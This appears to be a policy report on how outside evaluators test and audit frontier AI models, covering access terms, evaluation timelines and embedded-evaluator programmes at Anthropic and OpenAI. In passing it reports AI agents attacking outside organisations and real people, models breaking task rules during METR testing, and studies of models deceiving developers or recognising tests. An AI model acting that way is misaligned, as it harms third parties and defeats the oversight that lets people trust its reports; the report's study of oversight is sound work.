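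The bill's prospects changed in November 2026, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

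Under that version, somebody would have to decide whether the Illinois audit was more protective than the federal review. Illinois would have a stronger case for companies that the federal review leaves out than for the largest developers, because the federal review would assess those developers' frameworks more rigorously.

PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the nation's governors, through their association, proposed a compromise in November. The federal government would oversee risks of national and international scope, while states would regulate how people use AI in areas the states already oversee. Catastrophic risk from frontier models would seem to fall to the federal government under this proposal. Didech himself has said that a federal approach would be best and that Illinois acted because Congress had not.

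At the panel that Keith covered on 1 December 2026, the privacy group's director did not expect a comprehensive federal AI bill to become law within a year, and a Utah lawmaker was not confident that one would. If none does, the Illinois audit duty will begin a month after that year ends, unless a court blocks it first.

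## What access outside evaluators have been given in practice

Outsiders have been testing frontier models for several years, on terms they negotiated with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU Code of Practice, so some of the recent outside tests of their models may also count towards the Code's requirement to appoint external evaluators. By late 2026, some evaluators had more freedom to publish, but they did not clearly have more time to test models before release. There seems to be no documented case of an outsider repeating a developer's own test of dangerous capabilities and comparing the scores.

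### Tests before release

In 2025 two outside organisations evaluated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or undermine their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Each had less than a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time.

Both organisations conducted independent evaluations. Apollo found low rates of deception, but was concerned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues think that full transcripts of a developer's own evaluations could help settle such doubts. In November 2025 AISI published lessons from its alignment evaluations of this and two other Claude models. Alignment evaluations examine how a model behaves, whereas capability evaluations measure what it can do.

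METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is better documented, because METR published most of the terms alongside the results. METR received the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, both through an interface, and could read the model's raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). METR does not explain "railfree", but the word suggests that OpenAI had removed some or all of the safeguards. OpenAI may have removed the filters and left the refusal training in place, so this was not necessarily a helpful-only version. METR does not list output probabilities or internals among the things OpenAI provided, so this was black-box access.

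OpenAI also gave METR updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model on coding work. The guide is useful because the EU Code's list of information for evaluators does not mention this kind of software, known as scaffolding. METR does not state how many days of access it had.

METR used its own software tasks to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model broke a task's rules. When METR counted them as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, more than 20 times as long. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

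METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and it does not mention rerunning those benchmarks. METR's conclusion also doesn't confirm the claim in OpenAI's system card that the model did not reach "High", the level below Critical, because a model could reach High without reaching Critical.

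METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its text. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR was free to publish the parts that relied only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. That right would have covered METR's main conclusion if the benchmark scores had still been secret. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

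On 28 September 2026 AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters against hacking misuse, switched off. AISI had also used GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. Switching off the filters removes one obstacle to measuring a model's hacking ability, though any refusal training remains.

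In an independent evaluation, AISI used its own simulations to test how often the model would carry out unauthorised attacks. The evaluation measured the model's behaviour more than its ability. The institute's summary doesn't state how many days AISI had, what access it had to the chain of thought, or what rights OpenAI had over the text.

The public first learned of the institute's findings from the developer. OpenAI published its system card on 3 September, 25 days before the institute published its own account. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes results in the card from both AISI and Apollo Research. Publishing in this order lets customers learn the findings at launch, but the developer decides how much of the outside evaluation to include, and readers can't judge the selection until the evaluator publishes too.

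The software vendor MindStudio reported on its blog that Apollo had roughly three days to test Astra. A statement from Apollo or OpenAI would be stronger evidence. If the figure is right, Apollo had no more time for Astra in 2026 than it had for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and too little for even one 90-hour pass of the 60 cyber tasks.

A small computing budget can limit an outside test as much as a short schedule. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the usual caps on computing changed both the measured capability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. An outsider with a smaller budget than the developer could therefore get a lower score from the same model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give METR access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. When a company supplies the computing,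 the published terms should include the computing budget as well as the number of days.

Developers also have a stronger argument for strict security conditions than they did a year earlier. In one AISI cyber evaluation, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and published an account of its security changes on 1 October. Before handing over a model with fewer safeguards, a developer could reasonably ask an evaluator to show that its test environment is secure. Agreeing the conditions early would help, because a two-day security review would leave too little time for testing if the evaluator has only three days.

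### Reviews without a test

Some outside checks do not involve running the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several METR reviews of the company's Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. METR lists such reviews separately from its model evaluations.

A review of a risk report is a document review, in which METR can question whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, whether the company has overlooked a danger, or whether it has relied on a test that proves little. The model's version and safeguards matter to such a review only as facts that the report should state. The most important term of access is how much unpublished evidence the company supplies.

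Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside reviewers can read more of this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. This is a good argument for confidential reviews, but the public then has to trust the reviewer wherever the evidence stays secret.

Outsiders have also reviewed a company's records on site. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. They first had two days on site and later returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than human researchers'.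 One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong.

The investigation resembled transcript review more than the other kinds of check, although it examined an incident rather than a score. It also shows that access to records has limited use without enough time to read them. The 300 transcripts from the 60 cyber tasks would cover up to 900 hours of work by the model. Three people could read the final minutes of every attempt in six days, but probably not the full record.

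### Why nobody seems to have repeated a developer's test

METR, Apollo and AISI used their own tests, and the reviewers of risk reports ran none. Using their own tests is sensible when time is short, because in a week an evaluator will probably learn more about a model's dangers from a test it already knows how to run than from setting up the developer's. It may also prefer to look for something the developer missed. But these choices leave the developer's published scores unchecked.

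Developers sometimes find errors in those scores. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier run. The wrong figures had been public for 19 days. HealthBench does not measure a dangerous capability, but the same kind of mistake could affect a cyber test. An outside evaluator using the correct settings would have got a different score, which might have revealed the error sooner.

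The card also shows that it can be hard to work out what to repeat, because a reproduction would have to use the right version of both the model and the test. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations after publication and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The card's comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

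Outside evaluators can get access to a model more easily when its developer has published the parameters. METR lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. It did 12 in partnership with the developers and three without company involvement. Those three covered models from DeepSeek or from DeepSeek and Qwen. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the open-weight model Kimi K3 in 2026. Outsiders can keep the exact version of an open-weight model for as long as they like and set their own computing budget, but they still need the developer's tasks and code to repeat a private test.

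Some researchers doubt that evaluation methods are mature enough for close comparisons. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, warns that results vary more as testers move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents. Wide variation makes a single rerun less informative, but it also makes a developer's single reported figure less informative.

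### Surveys of access and the AEF-1 standard

For their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports by companies and outside evaluators. They found that access to models was inconsistent, that evaluators received limited information and often could not verify it, and that tests usually lasted days rather than weeks. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5, had one week. Charnock and colleagues also found some recent improvement. In some cases, evaluators saw models' chains of thought and had more time for testing.

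In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell reported that most outside assessments were limited to black-box access. METR's June 2026 evaluation was also black-box, although METR had access to a version with fewer safeguards and to the raw chain of thought, which ordinary customers often can't see. Both papers describe general practice and don't rank developers, so they don't show which company is the most open. A survey of public reports may also miss generous access that a company gave under a strict confidentiality agreement.

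Evaluators can cite AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, in negotiations. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its condition on access, which calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

The condition makes access depend on the purpose of the test. The public version of a chatbot is enough to test whether it refuses dangerous requests, but not to check a score from a helpful-only version. An evaluator could cite the condition to refuse an offer of unsuitable access, or to explain publicly why its result does not confirm the developer's.

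Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1 does not specify when each method of access is necessary, and their three access levels are partly meant to fill that gap. They also cite the standard in recommending that developers share the system prompt and the model's tools and permissions.

### The promises of September 2026

After the summer's security incidents, two companies promised much deeper access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators working inside it. They would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). On 12 September,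 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Amodei's list of duties does not include rerunning capability tests. An evaluator who verifies that a company follows its own safety practices does much the same job as an auditor in Illinois, but is promised far more access. "Employee-like" access is a useful standard because a company's employees run its tests. An evaluator with the testing team's access would have the tasks, the marking code and the helpful-only version of the model.

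OpenAI then published its own conditions on 22 September, setting out four areas for outside assessment and seven principles, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One of the principles was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, but it is harder to justify when an assessor's score doesn't match the developer's, because the company can correct its system card within a day.

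The third promise covers more companies. NPR reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. Because either an auditor or an evaluator would satisfy the pledge, a company could keep it by hiring an auditor who reads documents and never runs a model. The pledge also does not specify which version of the model the outsider would see, how long they would have or whether they could publish their findings.

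### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough that it hardly depends on Anthropic's fee, but it has an interest in their joint business, which a critical report could damage.

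METR's arrangement is more independent and better documented. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The six team members have company hardware and office space and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. As recently as March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred but "currently unfeasible" format.

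According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's staff may tell METR's team almost anything except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can ask METR to redact information in narrow categories that the two defined beforehand. The article adds that Anthropic will sort its outside evaluators into three tiers, based on their access and on whether they need permission to publish, so not every evaluator in the programme will have METR's freedom.

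These terms come closer to letting outside evaluators reproduce a test than anything in the three state laws. Rerunning 60 cyber tasks doesn't require user data, legal files or a description of the model's architecture. If Anthropic's risk assessors can use the tasks, the scaffolding and the helpful-only version, METR's team should be able to use them too. METR could then publish its score, since the number of tasks solved is unlikely to fall into a protected category. But Anthropic has promised access and risk assessments, not a rerun of any particular test, and six people examining a whole company may have more urgent work.

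Other evaluators are to follow. In October, Anthropic was working with SecureBio and in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face. METR was also investigating the incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide.

### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI announced its first four assessors, who have different tasks and different access, on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

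| Assessor | What it examines | Announced access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
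| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Its researchers work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's own software |

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said that these first assessments would focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of them is designed to check a dangerous-capability score. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest work, a planned review of OpenAI's own tests. But those tests measure behaviour such as deception, and the announcement does not mention a plan to repeat them and compare the results.

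Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two planned reports, and Apollo can then explain how the omission affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

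These publication terms are better than METR's in June, when OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

Several safety researchers considered the programme much weaker than Altman's pledge (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and that assessors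 can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

The critics are right that OpenAI's terms do not meet Altman's pledge. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have ordinary employee access, and the lack of an industry standard does not change what Altman promised. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed, Mother Jones reports. METR wrote in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being legally required to, but he agrees that the terms do not meet the commitment.

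How much the restrictions matter depends on the kind of check. An evaluator rerunning the 60 cyber tasks needs the model, the tasks and the code, but not the staff's messages. An evaluator checking whether the developer ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score could get the best evidence by talking to the people who ran it. If the developer chooses which staff the evaluator can speak to, the evaluator is less likely to hear about the other two runs.

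Goodfire's role is the least like an independent check, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests the firm values its independence, but evaluators should not have to assess a company that may want to buy them.

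The OpenAI assessments will take time to produce evidence. Even if Transluce and Apollo had both started on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Transluce's six-week assessment would end in late December and Apollo's four-month one in mid-March 2027. Apollo did not give a start date.

### Independence and the power to insist

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR lacks the legal powers that a government gives those supervisors and depends on Anthropic's permission.

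METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and reviews, which partly answers the objection about independence. Social ties are harder to remove in a small field, and disclosing them only warns readers to be careful. These ties matter more when a check depends on judgement, since friendship could affect an evaluator's view of whether a company's safety culture is adequate. If METR reran 60 tasks and published the transcripts and settings, other researchers could check its work regardless of the evaluators' social ties.

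The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic and OpenAI can narrow or end the access they have given, whereas a state can require evidence. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro. If the case reaches discovery, a judge could order OpenAI to produce records it has not agreed to show any of its four assessors.
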